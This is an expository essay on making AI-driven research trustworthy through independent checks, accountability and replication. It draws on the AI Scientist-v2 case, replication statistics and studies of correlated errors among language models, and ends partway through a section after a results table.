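# Independence, accountability and replication as design constraints for AI-driven research

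## What the three constraints are and how science has met them so far

AI-driven research is scientific work in which AI systems carry out steps that researchers used to do themselves. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, the robot scientist Adam, which investigated yeast genetics and was the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Adam worked on one kind of problem. AI research agents are more general. They are language models with tools that carry out several steps of a study (hypothesis, code, experiment, analysis, write-up) without a person directing each step. Such agents can produce claims faster than people can check them, so it matters what conditions an automated research system must meet before anyone relies on its results. Three candidates are independence (the work passes a check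 that does not share its errors), accountability (somebody answers for the result) and replication (somebody tests the claim again on new data).

### One automated study, from question to paper

The AI Scientist-v2 is an AI research agent from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and several university partners. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) used it to write three machine-learning papers and submitted them to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system. One paper scored high enough for acceptance.

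To produce that paper, the team prompted the system with the workshop's theme, negative and unexpected results, and it generated about forty ideas in two batches, from which people picked three. The idea behind the successful paper was to penalise a neural network for large changes between its successive internal representations, in the hope that it would cope better with new combinations of familiar parts. An idea can already be weak at this stage, as the reviewers noticed here when they all asked for a clearer reason why the penalty should help. The plan included established test sets and real tasks such as machine translation, but the finished paper used only synthetic arithmetic expressions.

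In the experimental phase, the system wrote and ran code, and marked an attempt as faulty if the code crashed or if a model that reads images found problems in the plots. A language model then chose the best attempt as the start of the next stage. Neither check could catch the most serious error in the study, an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, because code with such an overlap runs without crashing and produces normal-looking plots. A network that has already seen many of the test items may score well on them without having learned to generalise. The system also reran its best experiments with different random seeds, which Yamada and colleagues call "replication nodes". These reruns measure how much chance affects the result, but they can't expose a flaw in the code that builds the data, because every rerun uses the same code.

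The write-up introduced more errors. The manuscript described the penalty so loosely that readers could think it acted on the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when the code applied it to the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input symbols). One reviewer's summary makes this mistake. A caption also described a curve incorrectly, and the text contradicted a figure in which a rival model clearly did better.

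The reviewers gave scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Neither of the two reviews the team had permission to print mentions the overlap, which the team found by reading the code. The workshop was not very selective, with an acceptance rate of 70% against 32% for the main conference, according to a later account of the project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The same paper explains that people chose which manuscripts to submit, partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and this manuscript passed that screening with the overlap in it. The team withdrew the manuscript after review, as it had agreed beforehand.

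The system includes a language model that reviews the finished paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on past conference submissions. On those from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. But it recommended acceptance for 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at a different conference. This error rate matters more than overall accuracy for a check meant to stop bad work.

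### Three ways to repeat a study

Scientists use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, and some fields swap their meanings. Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, follow the US National Academies' definitions, in which a reproduction uses the same data and code and a replication collects new data. An example shows how the two differ from each other and from a third procedure, the robustness check. Suppose a researcher surveys 400 pupils and reports that those who sleep an hour longer score five points higher in mathematics.

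- **Reproduction** means obtaining a study's reported results again from its own data, with its code or its described method. A colleague takes the 400 records, repeats the calculation and sees whether five points come out.
- **Robustness check** means re-analysing the same data with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The colleague leaves out pupils who were ill, or allows for family income.
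- **Replication** means testing the claim again on newly collected data. The colleague surveys 400 other pupils.

These procedures catch different errors. If the original file accidentally lists sixty pupils twice, a reproduction returns exactly the same five points, and only new data or a careful inspection of the file can reveal the error. If family income explains both the sleep and the scores, the robustness check shows it, but a replication that copies the original analysis will find the five points again and give them undeserved support. The overlap in the AI Scientist paper is like the duplicated pupils, because rerunning the code would have reproduced the flaw along with the result.

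The decision whether to allow for income is a fork, a point in an analysis at which two or more choices are defensible. Ten forks with two branches each give 1,024 possible analyses. A multiverse analysis runs all, or very many, of the defensible combinations and reports the spread of results. A many-analyst study addresses the same problem by having many people (or models) separately test one hypothesis on one dataset and then comparing their results.

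### Independence, accountability and variety of methods

A check is independent if an error in the original work does not make the check more likely to miss that error. Belonging to a different organisation does not guarantee this. A rival laboratory that uses the same contaminated reagent is not an independent check on contamination, but a colleague down the corridor who uses a different instrument may be. When two analysts or models make errors on the same cases more often than chance would predict, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

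Variety of methods addresses the same concern across a whole field. If researchers use different instruments, datasets, models and statistical techniques, a defect in one affects only part of the literature, and comparison with the rest can reveal it. In a monoculture, many researchers rely on the same or similar models and methods, so they fail together.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a result, correct it, and bear consequences if it is wrong. This requires records of how the result was produced, as well as a name. The trace of an AI research agent is the full record of its prompts, tool calls, code and intermediate outputs. Provenance is the documented chain from data and code to a stated claim. Yamada and colleagues could find and explain the overlap because they had the code. Without such records, a person who signs for a result can't locate an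 error in it.

Human science met these constraints largely as a by-product of how it was organised. Independence came from rival laboratories, whose members had different training and something to gain from a competitor's mistake. Jamieson and McNutt credit this competition, along with structures that reward catching errors, with sustaining the "organized skepticism" of science. Accountability came from named authors with reputations to lose, and many journals now ask each author to state their contribution, which ties credit for a part of the work to responsibility for it. Repetition came from researchers who needed a published effect for their own experiments and tried to reproduce it first, and more recently from projects that repeat studies systematically. Methods also varied without anyone planning it, because thousands of researchers had different teachers and budgets.

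An automated system has none of these by default. In the version of The AI Scientist that Lu and colleagues describe, one OpenAI model proposes the ideas and also criticises the code, an Anthropic model writes the code, and further OpenAI models rank the attempts and handle the review stage. The designers divided the work this way partly because of cost. The checks are independent only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which is an empirical question.

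This is the reason to treat independence, accountability and replication as design constraints, which a system must meet, rather than as goals to trade freely against output. More papers don't make up for missing checks, because the value of each paper depends on whether a reader can rely on it. A hundred papers that share an undetected error are arguably worse than one such paper, since their agreement looks like confirmation. Science has never met these conditions in full, and no field replicates every claim, so the required level has to vary with the stakes. An exploratory result in machine learning can meet a lower standard than a drug trial. But this doesn't justify letting the standard drop unnoticed whenever production speeds up.

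### The human baseline

Researchers know fairly well how far human research falls short, at least in the social sciences. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that it had repeated 100 psychology studies and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 36% of them. Newer and broader figures come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026), SCORE involved 865 researchers and published three papers in April 2026.

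*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* starts from a random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Only 144 of them (24.0%) had available data. The SCORE team rebuilt the dataset from its sources for another 38, and assessed 143 of these 182 papers. Of those assessed, 53.6% were reproducible by the strict standard, which requires every reported statistic to match, and 73.5% by the approximate standard, which tolerates a deviation of 15% in the results and of 0.05 in P values. The reproducibility of most of the 600 papers is therefore unknown, because nobody could attempt to reproduce them.

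The accepted manuscript of the same paper, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), breaks the rates down by what the analysts had to work with. Its totals differ slightly from the published ones (145 papers, 52.6% and 72.1%). The counts include fractions because a paper with several claims can partly succeed.

| Material available | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
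|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only, dataset rebuilt | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The low figures in the last row do not necessarily mean that the original authors miscalculated, because an analyst who has to guess how somebody else cleaned a dataset will often guess wrong. Either way, the claim remains unconfirmed, which is a strong argument for keeping code and provenance records. Results are better where journals require both data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* covers 110 articles from such journals and reports that more than 85% of claims were reproducible and that 72% of the statistically significant estimates survived robustness checks.

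*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on replication, reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, using either newly collected data or existing data that the original study had not used. The two kinds of replication succeeded about equally often. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, or 49.3% if each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples can't be the main explanation for the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. However, some decline in effect size was to be expected because the project selected only positive results. A failed replication may also reflect a change in circumstances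 or a fault in the replication itself.

The replication success rate also depends on how success is measured, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures. The highest rate comes from testing whether the combined evidence from the original study and the replication is significant. This is not an independent check in the sense above, because an error in the original study also affects the combined result.

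The third paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), is a many-analyst study covering 100 published studies. For each one, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the data behind one claim.

So an AI system whose claims replicated half the time would do about as well as the social and behavioural science from 2009 to 2018 that the SCORE papers cover. The comparison is limited because The AI Scientist works in machine learning. The human errors were also not independent of one another. The replication paper lists leaving negative results unpublished and using a significance threshold to decide what to publish among the common explanations for failed replications, and such habits push many laboratories in the same direction.

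### What AI research agents can do in 2026

By the middle of 2026, agents could take a study through every stage from idea to manuscript, though not with equal reliability. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June, describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours and another that ran more than twenty experiments overnight and removed claims that the results did not support. It finds agents strongest on structured tasks that something outside the model can check, and much weaker on work that requires novelty or scientific judgement. For instance, generated code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and the mistake then passes into the analysis and the manuscript. The survey concludes that output is outpacing verification. This verification gap, the difference between the rate at which claims appear and the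 rate at which anyone can check them, varies by field. Another survey, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), finds automation furthest advanced in the computational and formal sciences, where a machine can read the results and easily replay the work. A computer can quickly rerun a program or check a formal proof, but in wet-lab biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences, a check may have to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover or people to answer a questionnaire, and a faster agent does little to shorten that wait.

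## Theory: how much a second check adds, and when it adds little

When checks are slow or expensive, researchers need to know how much each one adds. In simple cases they can calculate this exactly using probability theory, and the result depends heavily on whether the check shares the errors of the work it examines.

### Replication with and without a shared flaw

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and one study tests each hypothesis with a power of 0.8 (a true effect gives a positive result 80% of the time) and a false-positive rate of 5%, the studies return 80 true positives and 45 false ones. A positive result is therefore true in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, by John Ioannidis, uses the same reasoning: the chance that a finding is true depends on its prior probability, the power of the study and the significance level.

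A second team repeats the 125 positive studies on new data. If it works independently, it confirms 64 of the 80 true findings and, by chance, 2.25 of the 45 false ones. A finding with two positive results is then true about 97% of the time. But if both teams rely on the same faulty measure, and the fault makes half of the false positives come out positive again, the second team confirms 22.5 false findings along with the same 64 true ones, so only 74% of the findings with two positive results are true.

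A positive replication multiplies the odds that a finding is true by the rate at which true findings repeat, divided by the rate at which false ones do. A positive result from the independent team multiplies the odds by 16 (0.8/0.05), while one from the team with the shared fault multiplies them by 1.6 (0.8/0.5). In this example, a positive replication gives at least 90% certainty only if no more than about 16% of false positives repeat.

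More replications of the same kind don't fix this problem. If the fault produces a positive result every time, a third positive study lowers the probability that the finding is true from 74% to 69%, and a fourth lowers it to 65%. The probability falls because a true finding would fail to replicate one time in five and one caused by the fault never would, so an unbroken run of successes is mild evidence for the fault.

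The number of attempts matters as well as the number of successes. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general case, in which at least r of n independent studies give a positive result. The probability that the finding is true is

R·B(1−β, r, n) / [R·B(1−β, r, n) + B(α, r, n)]

where R is the prior odds, 1−β the power, α the false-positive rate, and B(p, r, n) the probability of at least r positives in n studies when each is positive with probability p. If ten teams test every one of the 1,000 hypotheses, at least one team gets a positive result for about 361 of the 900 false ones. A hypothesis with at least one positive result is then true only 22% of the time. With at least three positives out of ten, the figure rises to about 90%. For long shots even this isn't enough. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, Moonesinghe and colleagues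 calculate, three positives from ten studies with a power of 80% leave the probability at 0.9%. One AI research agent can easily do the work of all ten teams, so a reader needs to know how many attempts it made.

These calculations assume that nobody reports selectively. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply to critics, shows how bias limits the probability that a reported finding is true. If bias turns a share u of negative results into reported findings, that probability can't exceed 1 − u/(R + u), where R is the prior odds, even if the samples are large enough to eliminate random error. With the odds used here (1 to 9) and u at 10%, the limit is 53%.

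### Checkers who miss the same errors

A similar calculation applies to reviewers, human or machine, who look for errors in finished work. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses correlate, the probability that both miss it is

p² + φp(1−p)

where p is the miss rate and φ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers who always miss the same things. At φ = 0.6 this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. Out of 1,000 errors, a single checker lets 200 through. An independent colleague reduces these to 40, but the correlated colleague only to 136.

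An error that gets past the first checker has a 68% chance of also getting past the correlated second checker. An independent checker that misses half of all errors would be more useful as the second check, because the two together would let through only 10% of errors. So it can make sense to choose a weaker checker for the sake of independence, even if another model has a higher benchmark score.

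For larger panels, the effective number of checks is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, but correlated errors cancel less, so an average of ten correlated judgements is only as precise as an average of fewer independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten checks are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent checks.

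| Actual checks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Two independent checks are therefore worth slightly more than a hundred checks with ρ = 0.5. Language models that judge answers have this problem too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the ceiling for its panel at about 2.6 independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that sixteen judges are worth about 4.7 independent ones.

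*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out, however, that an average correlation can hide the value of a check that helps only in a few identifiable cases. A panel of five models may need outside help only when it splits three to two, and one system the paper cites calls in a logic solver in those cases. Averaged over all cases, the solver might look like a poor addition.

The average also doesn't show why checks fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the chance that all of several trained models misclassify the same case, and distinguish two causes. One cause is the random choices made during training, in which case retraining on the same data with new random choices may produce a model that gets the case right. The other is unrepresentative data, in which case retraining on the same data hardly helps.

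Their example of bad data is a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. The chance that a sample of n people includes nobody from the group is (1−p)ⁿ, and every model trained on such a sample lacks information about the group. If the group is 1% of the population, a sample of 100 people misses it 37% of the time, and the sample must include at least 459 people to bring that chance below 1%. The AI Scientist-v2's reruns with new random seeds had the same limitation.

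### Why the likeliest replicators are the least independent

Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists create this kind of dependence by working closely together. Scientists rarely confirm an old finding by accident, though they may make a discovery that way. People who try to confirm a result usually work on the same problem as the original researchers, understand their method and trust them, and often share data, equipment or collaborators with them.

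These ties make the replication possible. A scientist who can't follow a colleague's methods and knows nothing about their reputation or data has no reason to trust the result. But the same ties also pass on the original team's assumptions. As the ties within a field grow closer, its members see more confirmations and become more certain, while each confirmation adds less evidence.

One of their examples is the TEA laser, which as late as 1975 nobody had managed to build without people who had built one before. Another is Bruno Latour's account of Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which Pasteur demonstrated on farms that could stay as clean as a laboratory. In a sense, he had replicated his laboratory along with his result. This is acceptable for a technology, which only has to work under its makers' conditions, but a scientific claim usually has to hold more widely.

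Close colleagues can still be useful as checkers because they have the skill to repeat a difficult experiment properly. We can use the first calculation to weigh this skill against independence. Suppose outsiders detect only half of the true effects but don't share the fault. A positive result from them is strong evidence, raising the chance that the finding is true from 64% to 95%, whereas a positive result from skilled insiders who share the fault raises it to 74%. A negative result from the outsiders lowers the chance only to 48%, because they often miss true effects, so it is a reason to look again.

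Duede and Evans illustrate their argument with examples and rely on earlier work for measurements. This work includes a 2019 study by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, whose title is also its finding.

They also suspect that open science, which makes data and code freely available, can make the problem worse. Whichever dataset or program does best early on tends to become the standard, and funders may then stop paying for alternatives that look redundant. This is compatible with the SCORE results, in which papers with shared data and code were by far the easiest to reproduce. Shared code can help a colleague reproduce a result, but the colleague may also be tempted to reuse a faulty program when replicating it. A careful replicator can run the original code on the original data and then write new code for the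 new data.

Duede and Evans propose four remedies:

- Universities should keep scholars from many disciplines together in one place, where chance meetings expose them to unfamiliar work.
- Students should try out new combinations of methods and problems, instead of learning only the approach their department settled on long ago.
- Funders should have a competition policy, modelled on the rules against monopolies, so that important findings get an independent assessment and several approaches to a problem survive.
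- Developers should build AI as an "alien intelligence" that predicts where human researchers will crowd together and looks elsewhere.

The competition policy addresses dependent confirmation most directly, because a funder can pay a team with no ties to the original one. The case for the university rests on a survey in which authors reported more influence from colleagues in other departments of their own institution, which has more to do with discovery than with checking. Duede and Evans admit that most current AI systems use much the same architecture, so AI could just as easily narrow the range of approaches as widen it.

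### Methods that fail in different ways

A replicator who copies a method copies its faults, and one way round this is to test the claim by methods with different weaknesses. Researchers call this triangulation, and the psychologist Marcus Munafò and the epidemiologist George Davey Smith are among its advocates. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a closely related idea, robustness analysis, in which a result earns trust because several procedures detect it. (A robustness check is narrower, since it varies the analysis of a single dataset.)

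In the survey, pupils who slept longer scored five points higher in mathematics, but family income might explain both. A researcher could compare scores at one school before and after it moved its first lesson to a later hour. Family income would change little over that period, but a new mathematics teacher might have arrived. An experiment that randomly assigned pupils to an earlier bedtime would deal with both problems, though it might be small, and the pupils would know they were being watched. If all three methods gave a difference of roughly five points, a sceptic would have to argue that three separate faults happened to produce about the same number.

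Agreement of this kind is convincing only to the extent that the methods are independent. If all three studies used the same badly written mathematics test, all three could be wrong for the same reason. In a passage that Duede and Evans quote, Wimsatt warned that the procedures must be at least partly independent, and that researchers who wrongly presume they are get "illusory robustness". Disagreement is harder to interpret, because different methods rarely measure exactly the same thing. For example, an extra hour of sleep may do more for a pupil who chose it than for one who had it imposed.

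In some fields, a discovery can be checked by a completely different method from the one that produced it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe gravitational-wave detector designs produced by an AI system. After half a year of analysis, Krenn and his collaborators still couldn't explain why the designs worked, but they could calculate a design's performance by hand or with other software, independently of the algorithm that found it. The calculation still relies on the same physical theory as the search, and the detectors are so far better only in theory.

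### Dividing the work and slowing the news

Triangulation requires researchers to pursue different methods, but sensible researchers might not do so. If they all read the same evidence and pick the most promising approach, they will all pick the same one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this problem. As the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarize his model, scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than scientists who seek only the truth. In a made-up example, ten researchers who all use method A have a 60% chance of solving a problem. If three of them switch to the less promising method B, the chance for A falls to 55%, but B now has a 30% chance. If the two chances are independent, the community succeeds 68.5% of the time. A researcher who seeks only the truth still prefers A because it is more likely to work.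 A researcher who wants credit has a reason to switch, because ten people sharing a 60% chance get 6% each, while three people sharing a 30% chance get 10% each. Michael Strevens makes a similar case for the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

Variety can also disappear when results spread so widely that nearly all researchers rely on the same study. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which was a reasonable response to a large and careful study. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

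Kevin Zollman modeled this situation in 2007 and 2010, and Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) explain and test his models in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. In the earlier model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and each starts with a random opinion. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, then updates this opinion by Bayes' rule, using the results of the doctors they are in contact with. If all the doctors settle on the old treatment, nobody collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent.

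Zollman compared networks in which every doctor sees all the results with rings in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings found the better treatment more often. In a connected group, a run of unlucky results with the new treatment reaches everyone at once and may persuade them all to drop it. In a ring, a few doctors are likely to keep using it long enough to find out that it works, and the others eventually learn from them.

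This advantage depends on the numbers Zollman chose. Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With six doctors, the ring's lead shrinks to about two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and vanishes at about 53%. The lead grows if each doctor treats fewer patients per round, and shrinks in large groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, doctors in the connected network find the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. Doctors in the ring always find it, but take 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

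Other changes to the model reverse the result. Connected networks do better if the doctors sometimes try the treatment they think is worse, or if some members of the group are biased and promote their own view. A real community can hardly tell which version of the model applies to it, because it is still trying to find out how much the two treatments differ. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore reject the general advice to reduce communication. Adding researchers or using larger samples achieves the same accuracy with less delay.

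One part of Zollman's conclusion holds across the models. A community needs a period in which its members pursue different options, which he calls transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements that help groups, from sparse networks to individual stubbornness, work by prolonging this period. Groups can also prolong it without secrecy. In *Better than Best*'s simulations, groups whose members randomly adopt any solution better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some members should test the option that currently looks worse. This is easy to arrange in a team of AI research agents, because whoever runs the team can assign the options.

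### Why data that suggested a hypothesis can't test it

Data can also lose their independence when a researcher uses them both to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 irrelevant traits of 400 pupils and looks for those that correlate with high mathematics scores. At a 5% threshold, about fifty traits will seem to matter by chance. If the researcher then picks one of the fifty as a hypothesis and tests it on the same 400 pupils, it will pass, because the same coincidence is still in the data. A p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the analysis without looking at the data.

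One solution is preregistration, in which researchers fix the whole analysis in advance. It is safe, but it rules out ideas that only occur to someone who has seen the data. The more popular solution is to set aside a random part of the data, the holdout set, and use it to test hypotheses formed on the rest, the training set. This works once, but if a hypothesis fails on the holdout and the researcher revises it and tests again, the holdout has helped to shape the new hypothesis and is no longer an independent check on it.

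In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who used the same holdout set to choose attributes and to test the resulting classifier. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the label with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst chose attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was more than 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data.

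Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The analyst explores the training set freely but has no direct access to the holdout.
2. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average, such as the share of cases that a classifier gets right.
3. The algorithm calculates this average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold (0.04 in the simulation), to which it adds a little random noise.
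4. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout value with some noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Changing one record hardly alters the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't adapt a hypothesis to chance features of particular records. In the simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry some information about the label, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to build a good classifier.

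Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but only until the number of failed validations reaches a limit that grows with the square of that size. An agent that tests thousands of poor hypotheses reaches this limit quickly, which is one reason analyses that are easy to run need more checking. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same team, gives a more general limit. If the analyst can ask arbitrary questions and each depends on earlier answers, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical algorithm can correctly answer many more than n² of them from n records.

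The guarantee in the technical paper *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) also assumes that the records are independent draws from the population of interest. The file that lists sixty pupils twice breaks this assumption. A random split will put many of those pupils in both the training set and the holdout. The two averages will then tend to agree because they share records, and Thresholdout will confirm a result that it should have flagged. The same would happen with the overlapping data in the AI Scientist-v2 paper.

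## Experiments: do AI models and AI analysts err and choose alike?

The formula for correlated checks includes the correlation between two AI models' errors, which can't be derived from theory. Researchers estimate this correlation by giving many models the same questions with known answers. In other experiments, they give AI agents a dataset and an open question and record which analyses the agents choose. The results seem to conflict, because models often give the same wrong answers to test questions but disagree widely when they analyse data.

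### Questions with known answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. The models are roughly of the same generation as Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 2024.

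When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and 33% of the time on HELM, where questions have four. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

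Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues showed that this affects checking by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

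*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). These errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

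Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier work. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters knew nothing and answered 50% every time, their errors would have a correlation of 1, though neither would have a mistaken belief about any event. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

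Human checkers may share some of these biases. On questions that closed before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors varied across five subject areas in much the same way as the models' errors (correlation 0.87). Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and the resemblance did not appear in a smaller set of later questions. But because models learn from human writing, a human check may not be independent of them.

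### How much agreement is too much

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unconnected models each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model misses 30% of the questions overall, and both miss the same question 13% of the time, compared with 9% if all the questions were equally hard. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.19 between their errors.

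Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of monoculture depends on a null model, an assumption about how often models would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues, who also included Garg, had assumed that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a null model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

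However, the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model in the sample misses a question, the method classifies it as hard, whatever the reason. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. They saw the same effect with 57 simple classifiers they trained on income data. The 40 random forests looked independent until the sample included classifiers of other types.

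Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to choose null models on theoretical grounds and to report whether the conclusion holds under several of them. For HELM, they can't tell whether difficulty or monoculture explains the agreement. In the Hugging Face data, they still find some monoculture, because the models cluster more by developer and family than by accuracy or subject strengths. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses another baseline, which allows for wrong answers that models in general are likely to choose. It estimates from the remaining models how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and counts only agreement beyond that.

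A team doesn't need to settle this question to estimate how many errors a second model will let through. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model misses 43% of the first model's errors instead of 30%, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the team looks for a better check. If the models share a gap in their training data, a model with different training may help. If the errors are hard for any model to notice, the team needs another kind of check, such as new data or a calculation by a different method.

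### Measurements on models from 2026

Newer models share errors too, and question difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of the overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 cases with a known answer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. By the formula for two checkers, when one of these models is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

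The researchers then adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by how well weaker open-weight models (which anyone can download) did on the same cases. Across six leading models, the average correlation stayed at 0.47. On a second dataset, it fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. This is the best available answer to the objection about difficulty, but it isn't conclusive. Strong models may find different cases hard than weaker ones do, and a mistake in the answer key makes all accurate models look wrong.

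Other recent studies used different tasks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 15 models exam questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi problems, which require a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) had models predict regression coefficients for use where data are scarce. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks.

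| Study | Models | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 15, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mixed exam questions | 0.46 |
| Chen | The same 15 | Harder exam questions | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better response | 0.56 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Small models | Fermi problems | 0.59 |
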